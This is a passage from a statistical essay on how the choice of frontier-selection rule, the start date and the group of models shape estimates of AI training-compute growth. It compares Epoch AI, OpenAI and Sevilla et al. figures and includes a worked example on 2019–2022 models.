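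| 2 OOM below the mean | 98% | 3.5x a year |

At 4.1x a year, the field moves from the top row to the bottom in about six and a half years. Fitting a separate line to each part of the series would show growth accelerating from 1.2x to 3.5x a year, even though the true rate never changed. *Truncated Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2020) describes the effects of truncation on regression as counter-intuitive, and this false acceleration is an example.

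Truncated regression can correct the bias. It replaces the least-squares line with the line that makes the observed values most probable, given that each one had to exceed the floor. *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (2020) traces the method back to at least 1958 and offers a fast algorithm for it. The method assumes a shape for the missing part of the distribution, usually that the errors are normal. If that assumption holds here, the method recovers g, the growth of the typical model, so it doesn't help someone who chose a high floor in order to study the frontier.

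### Catch-up

The discussion so far has treated all models as coming from one distribution. In practice, analysts often fit a trend to a smaller group, such as language models or one country's models, which may start well below the frontier. To catch up, the group's training compute has to grow faster than the frontier's.

If the group starts D orders of magnitude below the frontier and closes the gap in T years, then during those years

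group's growth = frontier's growth + D/T

with both rates in OOM a year. Suppose the frontier grows 5x a year, and a group that starts 2 OOM below it catches up in four years. The group grows about 16x a year until it arrives, then 5x. A single line fitted to ten years of evenly spaced data, including the four years of catching up, gives 7.5x, a rate at which the group never grew.

The group's compute can grow faster than the frontier's only until its largest models are the largest anywhere. After that, the two grow at the same rate. Extrapolating the 7.5x rate for another five years would overestimate the group's compute by a factor of about 7.6.

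The effect remains when models are ranked within the group, because the group's top ten may all be small by the standards of the field. Ranking all models before filtering, as in Epoch's comparison with China, removes it. The main real example is language models, which Epoch found caught up with the wider frontier around 2020.

### Why the intervals stay narrow

Frontier rules discard most of the data, so one might expect their slopes to have wider intervals. Often they don't, because the rules also remove much of the scatter. For a fitted line, approximately,

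standard error of the slope = scatter around the line / (√number of models × standard deviation of release dates)

If the models follow a normal distribution, the Z-score rule with a threshold of 0.76 keeps the top 22 percent. The smaller sample alone would roughly double the standard error of the slope. But the models that pass all lie in the upper tail, and their standard deviation is only 48 percent of that of the full distribution. The two effects almost cancel, so a fit to these models is about as precise as a fit to all of them.

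Epoch AI's data show the same narrowing. Epoch cross-validated its fits by repeatedly setting aside a tenth of the models, fitting a line to the rest and measuring how far the line missed the ones set aside. For all notable models, the mean squared error was 3.27, or a typical miss of 1.8 OOM. For the running top ten it was 0.74 (0.86 OOM), and it fell to 0.53 (0.73 OOM) without the two AlphaGo programs. The bootstrap resamples these tightly grouped points, so the slope varies little from one sample to the next.

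The confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about which selection rule to use, because every resample is drawn from the models already selected. In Epoch's data from 2010 to June 2020, training compute grew an estimated 3.2x a year for notable models (90 percent interval of 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x a year for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x). These estimates are compatible even though their intervals don't overlap, because one describes notable models in general and the other describes the largest.

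More data wouldn't make these estimates converge. In the imaginary field, more decades of similar data would narrow the interval for all models around 4.1x, while the interval for the yearly maximum would narrow around a higher rate as long as releases kept multiplying. Both intervals would be correct, but a reader couldn't infer either one from the other.

An analyst could instead resample the whole database and reapply the selection rule to each sample. That would capture some uncertainty about which models qualify, but it works badly for ranking rules. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37 percent of the original models on average, including some of the largest, and duplicates others, so the resampling itself shifts the threshold for qualifying. Even without this problem, the method would apply a single rule throughout, so it would not measure the uncertainty that comes from choosing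 between rules.

### How far the model fits real AI releases

The results on maxima, truncation and catch-up are mathematical and hold for any field that meets the stated assumptions. They plausibly explain the gap between Epoch's slopes, but whether they do depends on how the number and spread of real models changed.

Sevilla and colleagues had 20 models for 2010 to 2016 and 79 for 2016 to 2022, but those counts depend on which models the compilers judged notable and could find. Adding a hundred small models to the database would raise the count without changing the size of the largest model.

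The dates of the records can't show what drives the frontier either. Krug shows that an exponentially growing population and a steadily rising mean both produce records at a constant rate. *On the records* (2017) reports that with a widening spread, long and short waits between records would tend to alternate. The seven to nine records between 2016 and 2022 are too few to reveal such a pattern.

Real compute values also don't follow a normal distribution very closely. In the 2022 data, the line for all models ends at about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and the line for record-setting models at about 10^24, only 1.2 OOM higher. With 13 releases a year, roughly the number in the later data, a normal distribution with a spread of one OOM would put the yearly maximum about 1.7 OOM above the mean. With a spread of 1.8 OOM, as in Epoch's later data, the gap would be 3 OOM. The observed gap is probably smaller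 because very small models stretch the distribution downward more than very large ones stretch it upward. If so, the overall spread overstates how much additional releases raise the frontier, and one OOM is probably a better guide than 1.8.

Releases are also not independent draws. Developers buy the same generations of chips, read the same papers and respond to the same investors, so their models tend to be large or small together. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves that the expected maximum is still at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean when draws are related, but it can be much lower. If every pair of models released in a year had a correlation of 0.5, the expected maximum would be only 71 percent as far above the mean as with independent draws. The 5.1x in the main example would fall to 4.8x.

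The most serious problem is that companies know roughly how much compute the largest models used, and some set their budgets to exceed it. Sevilla and colleagues cited rough cost estimates for two such flagship projects, $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, and noted that AlphaGo Zero's publicity might have justified its cost. A company's decision to spend $35 million on a Go program has little to do with how many small academic models are released that year.

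If such budgets determine how fast frontier compute grows, the frontier has its own growth rate, and its lead over the typical model reflects a real difference in spending. The imaginary field can produce much the same gap without such a difference. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that it was hard to tell, without inside knowledge of the companies, whether the flagship projects continued the existing trend or were separate from it.

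## Comparing rules on the same data

Published estimates of growth rarely differ only in their selection rule. In a 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues found growth of about 2.3x a year for large-scale models, and in 2024 Epoch AI found 5.3x a year for frontier models. Epoch used a different rule, but it also covered a longer period (2010 to May 2024, rather than 2016 to 2022) and had 333 compute estimates rather than 98. When it applied the old rule to the new data for the full period, it got 3.7x. The change of rule therefore accounts for less than half of the gap between 2.3x and 5.3x on a logarithmic scale.

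Epoch AI's current figure of 5x a year is close to the 5.3x from 2024, but it doesn't necessarily confirm the earlier estimate. The current figure covers the top five language models since 2020, so the rule, the period and the kind of model have all changed, and the effects of these changes may have partly cancelled out.

### Changing only the rule

To isolate the effect of the rule, an analyst has to keep everything else the same:

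1. Save one copy of the database and note its date.
2. Fix the period, the kinds of model that count and the type of fit.
3. Apply each rule once to the whole copy, and mark every model with the rules it passes.
4. List the models that pass one rule but not the other.
5. Draw a random resample of the marked models, fit one line per rule to that same resample, and record the difference between the two slopes. Repeat about 1,000 times.

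The middle 90 percent of the recorded differences is a 90 percent interval for the effect of the rule. If the slopes are in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, a difference of d means one annual growth factor is 10^d times the other.

The download date matters because Epoch AI updates the data daily. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.1x a year in its 2024 analysis and 4.7x in a later regression. The difference between a new top-ten slope and the old 4.1x would therefore include some of this change as well as the effect of the definition.

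The analyst should fit the same kind of trend line under both rules, even if a line whose slope changes partway through would suit one of the lists better. Otherwise the analyst would be comparing one rule's average growth over the whole period with the other rule's growth over part of it.

Listing the models that enter and leave when the rule changes shows where a difference in growth estimates comes from. Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth since 2018 shows how much the choice of models can matter. Chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and training time 1.53x, which multiply to 3.6x, but training compute itself grew 4.17x. The three rates came from partly different models because the database often has some of these quantities for a model but not others. When Epoch used only the models with all three, their product grew 4.27x, close to the direct figure. Cottier and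 colleagues had the same problem with costs. The purchase cost of training hardware grew 2.5x a year, while their other trends implied about 2x. They attributed the discrepancy to different models appearing in each analysis.

Social scientists use a more general version of this method that varies many choices at once. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a paper on computational social science, collects the following definitions. Steegen and colleagues introduced "multiverse analysis" in 2016, which means running an analysis on all the data sets that reasonable processing choices would produce. Klau and colleagues proposed a "vibration ratio" in 2020, which is the largest estimate divided by the smallest. This ratio is convenient for comparing selection rules because a ratio of 1 would mean that the choice of rule made no difference.

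### Testing the difference between two slopes

The resamples in step 5 have to be shared because two rules usually select many of the same models. If a resample happens to contain an unusually large recent model three times, both slopes will probably rise, and the difference between them may hardly move. The standard error of the difference depends on this correlation, r:

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

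Readers can't calculate the standard error of the difference between two rules' growth estimates from the published intervals alone. *Simple Methods of Determining Confidence Intervals for Functions of Estimates*, a paper on medical statistics, describes the same problem in journal articles, where the standard error of a comparison "depends upon unreported correlations among the published estimates".

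*Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to surveys of maternal and child health, explains that if two 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap, the estimates differ significantly at the 5 percent level. Two estimates can also differ significantly when their intervals overlap.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of training frontier models grew 2.4x a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. When they left out models trained on TPUs, Google's own chips, whose costs they had to guess at, the estimate rose to about 3x, with an interval of 2.4x to 3.7x. The intervals overlap a good deal, but the two estimates are correlated because most of the models in the second list are also in the first. A t-test that allowed for this correlation gave a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear less than 1 percent of the time if the true rates were equal.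 Basing costs on cloud rental prices instead gave growth of 2.5x a year, which was not significantly different from the main estimate by the same test (p = 0.13).

Epoch AI similarly used the bootstrap to compare the slope of the combined product with the slope of training compute. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 0.7, which includes zero, so the two slopes were statistically indistinguishable.

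Both tests compare costs or components of compute, but an analyst can use the same method to compare definitions of the frontier by replacing only the two lists.

### Epoch's 2024 comparison

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis has the best published comparison of selection rules. A footnote gives the result of applying the old definition to the new data. All three results below come from log-linear fits covering 2010 to May 2024.

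| Rule | Growth factor | 90% interval | Doubling time | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score above 0.76 (old definition) | 3.7x a year | 3.4x to 4.0x | 6.4 months | 6.0 to 6.8 |
| All notable models | 4.1x a year | 3.7x to 4.6x | 5.9 months | 5.5 to 6.4 |
| Running top 10 (new definition) | 5.3x a year | 4.9x to 5.7x | 5.0 months | 4.8 to 5.2 |

Training compute grew slightly more slowly for frontier models than for all notable models under the old definition of the frontier, but considerably faster under the new one. The two definitions could therefore lead a reader to opposite conclusions about whether the frontier is pulling away from other models.

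The top-ten growth factor is 1.43 times the Z-score one. Epoch didn't publish an interval for this difference, but the intervals it published for the two definitions imply a 90 percent interval for the ratio of about 1.2 to 1.7 in the worst case, where the errors in the two slopes always run in opposite directions. Sampling error in the slopes is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. More plausible causes are those that make selection rules diverge in general, such as a growing number of releases and a changing spread.

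The smaller gap, between the Z-score rule and all notable models, is harder to judge. The intervals overlap between 3.7x and 4.0x, and the difference would be significant at the 10 percent level only if the correlation between the two slopes were above roughly 0.4. A correlation of that size is possible because every model that passes the Z-score rule is also in the full list, but checking this would require estimating both slopes on the same resamples.

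Over the 14.4 years of the data, growth of 5.3x per year compounds to well over a hundred times as much as growth of 3.7x per year. The two fitted lines must therefore be far apart at the start, at the end or at both.

### Varying the threshold within one rule

Most published robustness checks keep the same type of rule and change its threshold. Epoch AI did this for the running top N, and Sevilla and colleagues did it for the Z-score. The table gives Epoch's results for the smallest and largest N, the standard choice of ten, and the two values of N that produced the lowest and highest slopes. The Z-score growth factors are converted from the doubling times in the 2022 paper.

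| Rule and period | Threshold | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running top N, 2010 to May 2024 | N = 5 | 5.32x a year | 5.0 months |
| | N = 10 | 5.27x a year | 5.0 months |
| | N = 11 | 5.15x a year | 5.1 months |
| | N = 17 | 5.44x a year | 4.9 months |
| | N = 20 | 5.43x a year | 4.9 months |
| Z-score, 2016 to 2022 | Above 0.76 (20 models) | 2.2x a year | 10.3 months |
| | Above 0.60 (26 models) | 2.2x a year | 10.7 months |
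| | Above 0.54 (32 models) | 2.0x a year | 11.6 months |

Within each family of rules, the threshold makes little difference. The vibration ratio is 1.06 for top N and 1.09 for the Z-score, compared with 1.43 between the two families in the 2024 data. The top-N slopes show no consistent trend as N rises. The Z-score slopes fall each time the threshold is lowered, but with only 20 to 32 models, this could easily be chance. The 95 percent interval for the doubling time at the standard threshold runs from 7.6 to 21.9 months.

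In Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth, using the top 5, 10 or 15 models made no statistically significant difference to the total growth rate. The share of growth due to the increasing number of chips varied more, from about 48 percent among the top 5 models to 40 percent among the top 10.

These checks are narrower than they may seem because the slopes share much of their data. Every model in the running top five is also in the running top ten and top 20, and every model above 0.76 is also above 0.60. The slopes would therefore tend to agree even if the whole family of rules produced unusual estimates. A growing number of releases also steepens the slope at every N, so changing N can't detect that effect.

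In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues correctly found that moving the Z-score threshold for large models had only small effects. In 2024, however, a different kind of definition raised the growth factor by 43 percent. Testing different thresholds under one definition can therefore understate how much the growth estimate depends on the definition itself.

Even Epoch's sweep might have provided a warning if its published results had included values of N below 5. At N = 1, the rule selects only record-setting models, so the sweep would have covered another family of rules.

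The 2022 paper contains results for several groups of models over roughly the same years, 2016 to 2022. Its doubling times convert to growth of about 3.5x a year for all models, 2.7x for record-setting models (3.0x without two AlphaGo programs) and 2.2x for large-scale models. The vibration ratio, which is the highest rate divided by the lowest, is therefore 1.5 or 1.6. However, the intervals are too wide for these data alone to show that the underlying rates differ. For the seven record-setting models, the 95 percent interval for the doubling time is 2.3 to 19.3 months.

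Changing the family of rule doesn't always matter this much. In Cottier and colleagues' cost data, every rule they tried except distance from trend gave broadly similar growth. Agreement between families is much better evidence of a robust trend than agreement within one, because different families define the frontier in different ways. Analysts have to check for this agreement in each data set.

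### Whether top N is simply the better definition

Someone who prefers top N can reply that none of this counts against the 5.3x. If the new definition is better, then 3.7x comes from a method that its inventors have abandoned, and the gap between the two figures measures the old rule's faults. Researchers don't normally widen an estimate to include results from a method they have replaced.

Adding small models to the database doesn't change the top-N threshold. That is a reason to trust the rule's list of models, but it doesn't show that the slope measures what a reader wants to know. A growing number of releases steepens the top-ten slope even if no developer's plans have changed, but has little effect on the Z-score slope. The extra growth belongs in an estimate of how much compute the largest models use, but it is partly an artifact if the question is how fast developers are scaling up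 projects that are large for their time. The older Z-score rule may come closer to answering that second question.

Epoch AI recommended summarizing recent growth as 4x to 5x a year for both notable and frontier models, partly because it found that frontier growth had slowed since about 2018. This range excludes both 3.7x and 5.3x.

The reply therefore justifies using top N as the main definition when the question is about the largest models, but not calling 5.3x robust to the definition. The only published test of a different definition on the same data gave a clearly different result.

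### A worked example

The comparison can be done by hand on a short stretch of Epoch AI's public table of notable models. The example below runs from October 30, 2019, when DeepMind published AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, to April 4, 2022, when Google published the language model PaLM. It illustrates the method and does not estimate the trend. The window covers less than two and a half years and was convenient mainly because it starts and ends with a record and keeps the lists short.

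We used three rules to select models from the same table. The first keeps models that set a record for training compute, the second keeps models that ranked in the top five across all kinds of AI when they were released, and the third keeps every model trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. Models from before the window count toward the ranking but not toward the fit. The table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, far below earlier estimates, so it doesn't distort the selection under any of the rules.

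| Model | Release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Record | Top 5 | At least 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Oct 30, 2019 | 1.1 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Nov 5, 2019 | 2.1 × 10^22 | | Yes | |
| Noisy Student (L2) | Nov 11, 2019 | 2.6 × 10^22 | | Yes | |
| OpenAI Five | Dec 13, 2019 | 6.7 × 10^22 | | Yes | |
| Meena | Jan 28, 2020 | 1.1 × 10^23 | Tie | Yes | Yes |
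| GPT-3 | May 28, 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GShard (dense) | Jun 30, 2020 | 4.8 × 10^22 | | Yes | |
| mT5-XXL | Oct 20, 2020 | 8.2 × 10^22 | | Yes | |
| Switch | Jan 11, 2021 | 8.2 × 10^22 | | Yes | |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | Aug 11, 2021 | 3.7 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FLAN 137B | Sep 3, 2021 | 2.0 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HyperCLOVA 204B | Sep 10, 2021 | 2.0 × 10^23 | | Yes | Yes |
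| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | Oct 11, 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | | Yes | Yes |
| Yuan 1.0 | Oct 12, 2021 | 3.5 × 10^23 | | Yes | Yes |
| Gopher (280B) | Dec 8, 2021 | 6.3 × 10^23 | | Yes | Yes |
| GLaM | Dec 13, 2021 | 3.6 × 10^23 | | Yes | Yes |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Dec 23, 2021 | 1.0 × 10^24 | | Yes | Yes |
| InstructGPT 175B | Jan 27, 2022 | 3.2 × 10^23 | | | Yes |
| AlphaCode | Feb 2, 2022 | 2.4 × 10^23 | | | Yes |
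| LaMDA | Feb 10, 2022 | 3.6 × 10^23 | | | Yes |
| ST-MoE | Feb 17, 2022 | 2.9 × 10^23 | | | Yes |
| Chinchilla | Mar 29, 2022 | 5.8 × 10^23 | | Yes | Yes |
| PaLM (540B) | Apr 4, 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute for each list gives these slopes:

| Rule | Models | OOM a year | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | 5 | 0.51 | 3.2x a year | 7.1 months |
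| Running top 5 | 19 | 0.56 | 3.6x a year | 6.5 months |
| At least 10^23 FLOP | 17 | 0.28 | 1.9x a year | 12.7 months |

The top-five and fixed-floor lists have 13 models in common. The top-five list also has six models below 10^23 FLOP, all released before February 2021. These small, early models steepen its trend line. The fixed-floor list also has four models of between 2.4 and 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, all from January and February 2022. These flatten its trend line because they are mid-sized and come near the end of the period.

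The fixed floor's truncation effect, which comes from excluding the six early models, accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the two growth factors on a logarithmic scale. Dropping those models from the top-five list reduces its growth factor from 3.6x to 2.4x, and adding the four late ones then reduces it to 1.9x. The share is similar in the opposite order, where adding the late models first reduces the factor from 3.6x to 3.0x and dropping the early ones then reduces it to 1.9x.

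The difference between 3.2x for the records and 3.6x for the top five deserves much less weight. Meena's training compute equals AlphaStar's to the two digits Epoch prints, and counting Meena as a record raises the estimate from 3.2x to 3.5x. Leaving out the five records one at a time gives estimates from 2.9x to 3.8x, a range that includes the top-five figure.

The top-five list also excludes some models by small margins. ByT5-XXL, a Google language model from May 2021, used 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP when the threshold was 8.2 × 10^22. LaMDA used 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP when the threshold was 3.7 × 10^23. The compute estimates are not nearly accurate enough to show which side of the threshold such models fall on. Counting both would lower the top-five growth factor from 3.6x to 3.4x, still well above 1.9x.

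A full test would use shared resamples, but a simpler check needs no random numbers: delete one model at a time from every list it appears in, leave the other marks unchanged, and refit both lines. Without PaLM, the top-five growth factor falls from 3.6x to 3.3x and the floor's from 1.9x to 1.7x, so their ratio stays at about 1.9. Resampling the two lists separately would miss this shared movement and overstate PaLM's effect on the difference. Without AlphaStar, the top-five factor rises to 4.0x while the floor's falls to 1.8x, which raises the ratio to 2.2. Across all 23 possible deletions, the ratio stays between 1.7 and 2.2, so no single model is responsible for the gap between the two rules.

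## Start dates, slowdowns and restricted groups of models

The effect of a selection rule depends on the years the analyst covers, the shape of the fitted line and the kinds of model included. Three analyses published between 2018 and 2022 put the doubling time of training compute at 3.4 months, about 6 months and more than two years. Most of that disagreement came from these three choices rather than from the selection rule.

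### The disagreement of 2018 to 2022

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*. It covered 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5x a year. According to the caption of the main chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, they chose systems that were fairly well known, "used a lot of compute for their time" and came with enough information for an estimate. Compute rises 300,000-fold on the chart between AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017. Those two systems alone imply a doubling every 3.3 months, almost the same as the fitted rate.

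Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it in 2018. Lyzhov looked only at the largest training runs and counted about ten doublings of compute from 2015 to 2018, but less than one from 2018 to 2021. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, at an estimated cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

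Sevilla and colleagues summarized Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years. The result rested largely on a comparison of GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, with AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute, but Epoch has since cut its estimate for AlphaGo Zero so much that this ratio no longer holds. The 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues gave a doubling time of 5.6 months for 98 models released since 2010, and about 10 months for the large-scale models that began to appear in late 2015.

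To find out why their result differed from OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their data to the period Amodei and Hernandez had covered, which runs from AlexNet to AlphaZero, another DeepMind game-playing program. The table gives doubling times in months, with 95 percent intervals. Regular-scale models are below the Z-score threshold of 0.76.

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale (from September 2015) |
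|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) |
| Whole period | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2) |

Over the earlier period, their 31 models give a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 3.4 months from OpenAI's 15. The estimate therefore changed mainly because of the later years, and having about twice as many models made little difference.

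Sevilla and colleagues offered two readings. In the first, all models follow one trend, which slowed from a doubling every four months to one every five. The evidence for this slowdown is weak, since the intervals for the two doubling times overlap almost completely. It also doesn't explain why the doubling time in the table is longer for the whole period than for either part. That happens because the level of the trend drops at the end of 2017. The line for the earlier period ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the line for the later period starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. A single line through both periods has to be flatter than either. Much of the change in doubling time from 3.7 to 5.7 months therefore comes from this drop and would have appeared even if growth had never slowed.

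In the second reading, the large-scale models split off from the rest in late 2015. Under this reading, the doubling time for regular-scale models was nearly the same before and after 2017 (4.5 and 4.2 months), and OpenAI's estimate was high because it mixed the two groups. Sevilla and colleagues preferred this reading because a single trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017, and because they thought a sharp rise in funding explained the large models.

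Separating the groups explains part of the discrepancy. It reduces the drop at the end of 2017 from twentyfold to fivefold and closes about half of the gap in annual growth between the doubling times of 3.7 and 5.7 months. But a slowdown remains, because the doubling time of the large-scale models rose from 3.0 to 8.7 months. The intervals for the two estimates don't overlap, although the earlier estimate is based on only seven models. On the second reading, the slowdown therefore occurred among the largest models, where later studies also found it.

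The paper suggests four possible causes: the global chip shortage, difficulty building large computing clusters, budget limits, and large models that companies kept secret. The chip shortage began in 2020, so it can't explain a slowdown that started around the end of 2017.

### Whether growth at the frontier slowed

In 2023, Lohn tested directly for a slowdown, using models with at least a tenth of the previous record's compute. A line with a kink beat a straight line by 32 points on the Bayesian Information Criterion, where Lohn counts 5 to 10 points as strong evidence. On the Akaike Information Criterion, a similar score, Lohn put the odds against the straight line at fifty million to one. Those odds are probably too high, because both scores treat the models as independent observations, while under this selection rule one very large model raises the compute threshold for all later models.

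Later models still support the broader claim that the pace of the 2010s didn't last. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from the level Lyzhov calculated for 2021, the largest model of July 2025 would have used about 10^30 FLOP. Grok 4, released that month, used about 1/2,000 as much.

In 2024, Epoch AI ran similar tests on several groups of models. It compared a straight line with one that bends and one that jumps to a new level and can also change slope. It tried many break dates and kept the one with the best score, requiring at least ten models in each segment. Lower BIC scores are better, but scores can be compared only within a row.

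| Models (to May 2024) | Straight-line growth | BIC: straight / bend / jump | Growth after a bend | Growth after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable, from 2010 | 4.1x | 1,351.9 / 1,358.1 / 1,361.3 | 5.6x (3.9x to over 100,000x) | 4.6x (2.4x to over 100,000,000x) |
| Running top 10, from 2010 | 5.3x | 222.4 / 201.5 / 203.2 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |
| Notable language models, from June 2017 | 9.5x | 682.7 / 693.2 / 694.8 | 6.5x (1.5x to over 11,000x) | 71x (3.9x to over 9,000x) |
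| Top 10 language models, from June 2017 | 10.0x | 151.2 / 136.3 / 135.7 | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) | 6.7x (3.5x to 9.3x) |
| Google DeepMind's top models, from July 2012 | 4.9x | 186.2 / 160.1 / 152.5 | 3.5x (2.5x to 9.7x) | 5.2x (4.2x to 14.0x) |

The second row leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which would have exaggerated the slowdown. Even without them, both broken lines scored about 20 points better than the straight one. The bent line did better than the straight one in every bootstrap sample, and Epoch dated the bend to about the start of 2018. From this, Epoch concluded that frontier growth had slowed to 4.2x a year. Its later breakdown of compute growth, which starts in 2018, gives almost the same rate, and Epoch found that starting in 2017 or 2019 gave very similar results.

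The data support some kind of break at the frontier more firmly than they support a slower growth rate afterward. The scores for the bend and the jump differ by 1.7 points, which is too little to choose between them. With a bend, the estimated growth rate after the break is 4.2x a year. With a jump, it is 4.8x, with an interval that includes the original 5.3x. In Epoch AI's cross-validation, the bend improved prediction only slightly, lowering the mean squared error from 0.53 with the straight line to 0.51.

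The record-setting models in the 2022 paper show how a jump can look like a slowdown. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of these models doubled every 7.2 months before 2016 and every 7.5 months afterward, after removing the same two AlphaGo programs. The fitted level rose about 300-fold between the two periods. A continuous line fitted through these points would show very fast growth followed by slower growth, even though the pace within each period was nearly the same. This is more an illustration than a finding, because one period has only seven models and the other has nine.

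In the full set of notable models, Epoch AI found no robust bend in the growth trend. The 90 percent interval for the date of a bend ran from November 2013 to October 2023, too wide to locate one. The best-fitting bend was toward faster growth, and it significantly improved the fit when judged by a chi-squared test instead of BIC (p = 0.01). An analyst who relied on that test could have reported that compute growth was accelerating, even though growth at the frontier appeared to be slowing in the same database.

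### Why a slowdown can appear under one rule only

In orders of magnitude (OOM) a year,

frontier growth = growth of the typical model + yearly change in the frontier's lead

Frontier compute growth can therefore slow while the typical model's compute keeps growing at the same rate, as long as the frontier's lead stops widening. Epoch's estimates fit this pattern. Up to June 2020, frontier compute grew 6.9x a year and notable models' compute grew 3.2x, so the lead widened by about 0.33 orders of magnitude a year. Since 2018, frontier compute has grown 4.2x a year, almost the same as the 4.1x for notable models over the whole period. On these figures, the largest models stopped increasing their lead, and growth across the field as a whole didn't slow.

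Notable models also scatter much more widely around their fitted line than the running top ten do, so a modest bend is harder to detect among them. But scatter can't fully explain why notable models show no slowdown like the frontier's, because their best-fitting bend is upward. If scatter were hiding such a slowdown, the best-fitting bend should still be downward.

The slowdown at the frontier did not coincide with a halt in the growth of releases. Such a halt would slow only the frontier, because a rising number of releases makes the frontier grow faster than the typical model. Among notable models with compute estimates, Epoch AI lists 5 from 2010, 20 from 2017 and 62 from 2021, so the number grew slightly faster after 2017 than before.

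Epoch AI suggests a more concrete cause, the time needed to build hardware. Before 2018, most experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly. Training runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. This would slow compute growth for the largest models first, without affecting ordinary ones, which matches the pattern in the data. Epoch says it isn't confident in the explanation, and the fits can't confirm it because a limit on budgets would produce much the same pattern.

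Anyone claiming that compute growth slowed in 2018 therefore needs to specify which models they mean. The claim is reasonably well supported for the running top ten and for the near-record models that Lohn studied, but it has no support for notable models in general.

### Language models

In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024 (90 percent interval of 7.4x to 12.2x), the fastest growth of any large group. Epoch AI started the period at the release of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, partly because it had compute estimates for only 21 earlier language models.

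The start date makes a large difference. In the 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues fitted language models from 2009 to 2022 and found that training compute doubled every 4.8 months, or grew 5.7x a year. For vision models, it grew 4.0x a year. The data had also changed by 2024, so the start date doesn't explain all of the difference between 5.7x and 9.5x. But starting in 2017 makes the trend unusually steep, because language models were then far behind the frontier.

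Epoch AI's public list of notable models shows how far language models lagged behind the largest models of any kind. At the start of June 2017, a language model needed more than 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP to rank among the ten largest language models so far. The threshold for the ten largest models of any kind was 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, about a thousand times higher. Just before GPT-3 came out in May 2020, the two thresholds were 6.6 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a factor of two apart. Over those three years, the language threshold rose about 50x a year and the general one about 6x. By May 2024, the ten largest models of any kind all handled language, so the two thresholds were the same.

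A rate measured across those years mixes catching up with ordinary frontier growth. Training compute for the top ten language models grew 10.0x a year when fitted with a single straight line, but Epoch AI found a break around mid-2020. After the break, growth was 5.0x a year if the trend line bends there and 6.7x if it jumps. The two fits scored almost equally well, and Epoch acknowledged that growth of up to 7x a year was consistent with the evidence. The interval for the 5.0x estimate runs from 3.1x to 7.3x. Epoch labels it a 90 percent interval in the text but an 80 percent interval in the summary table, so the uncertainty may be somewhat larger than the text suggests.

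As with the frontier as a whole, the break shows up only near the top. For all notable language models, the straight line scored best, and the bent line beat it in only 23 percent of bootstrap samples. Someone relying on that group's statistics would keep the 9.5x estimate and could easily project it forward. The comparison with the wider frontier shows that this would be a mistake, because the catch-up had already ended.

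Epoch AI's current estimate of 5x a year starts in 2020, so it leaves out most of the catch-up. Epoch AI reports that the compute of the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since then, which takes 5.7 years at that rate. The estimate's interval, 4x to 6x, is narrower than the 3.1x to 7.3x of 2024, partly because there are more years of data and partly because the method changed. The 2024 analysis had to estimate when the break happened, and uncertainty about that date added to uncertainty about the slope. Fixing the start at 2020 removes this source of uncertainty from the interval, but the date of the break is still uncertain.

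Epoch left the estimate at 5x in its November 2026 update. The largest known training run is still Grok 4, from July 2025, so the unchanged estimate provides little evidence about growth over the previous 16 months.

### Single companies

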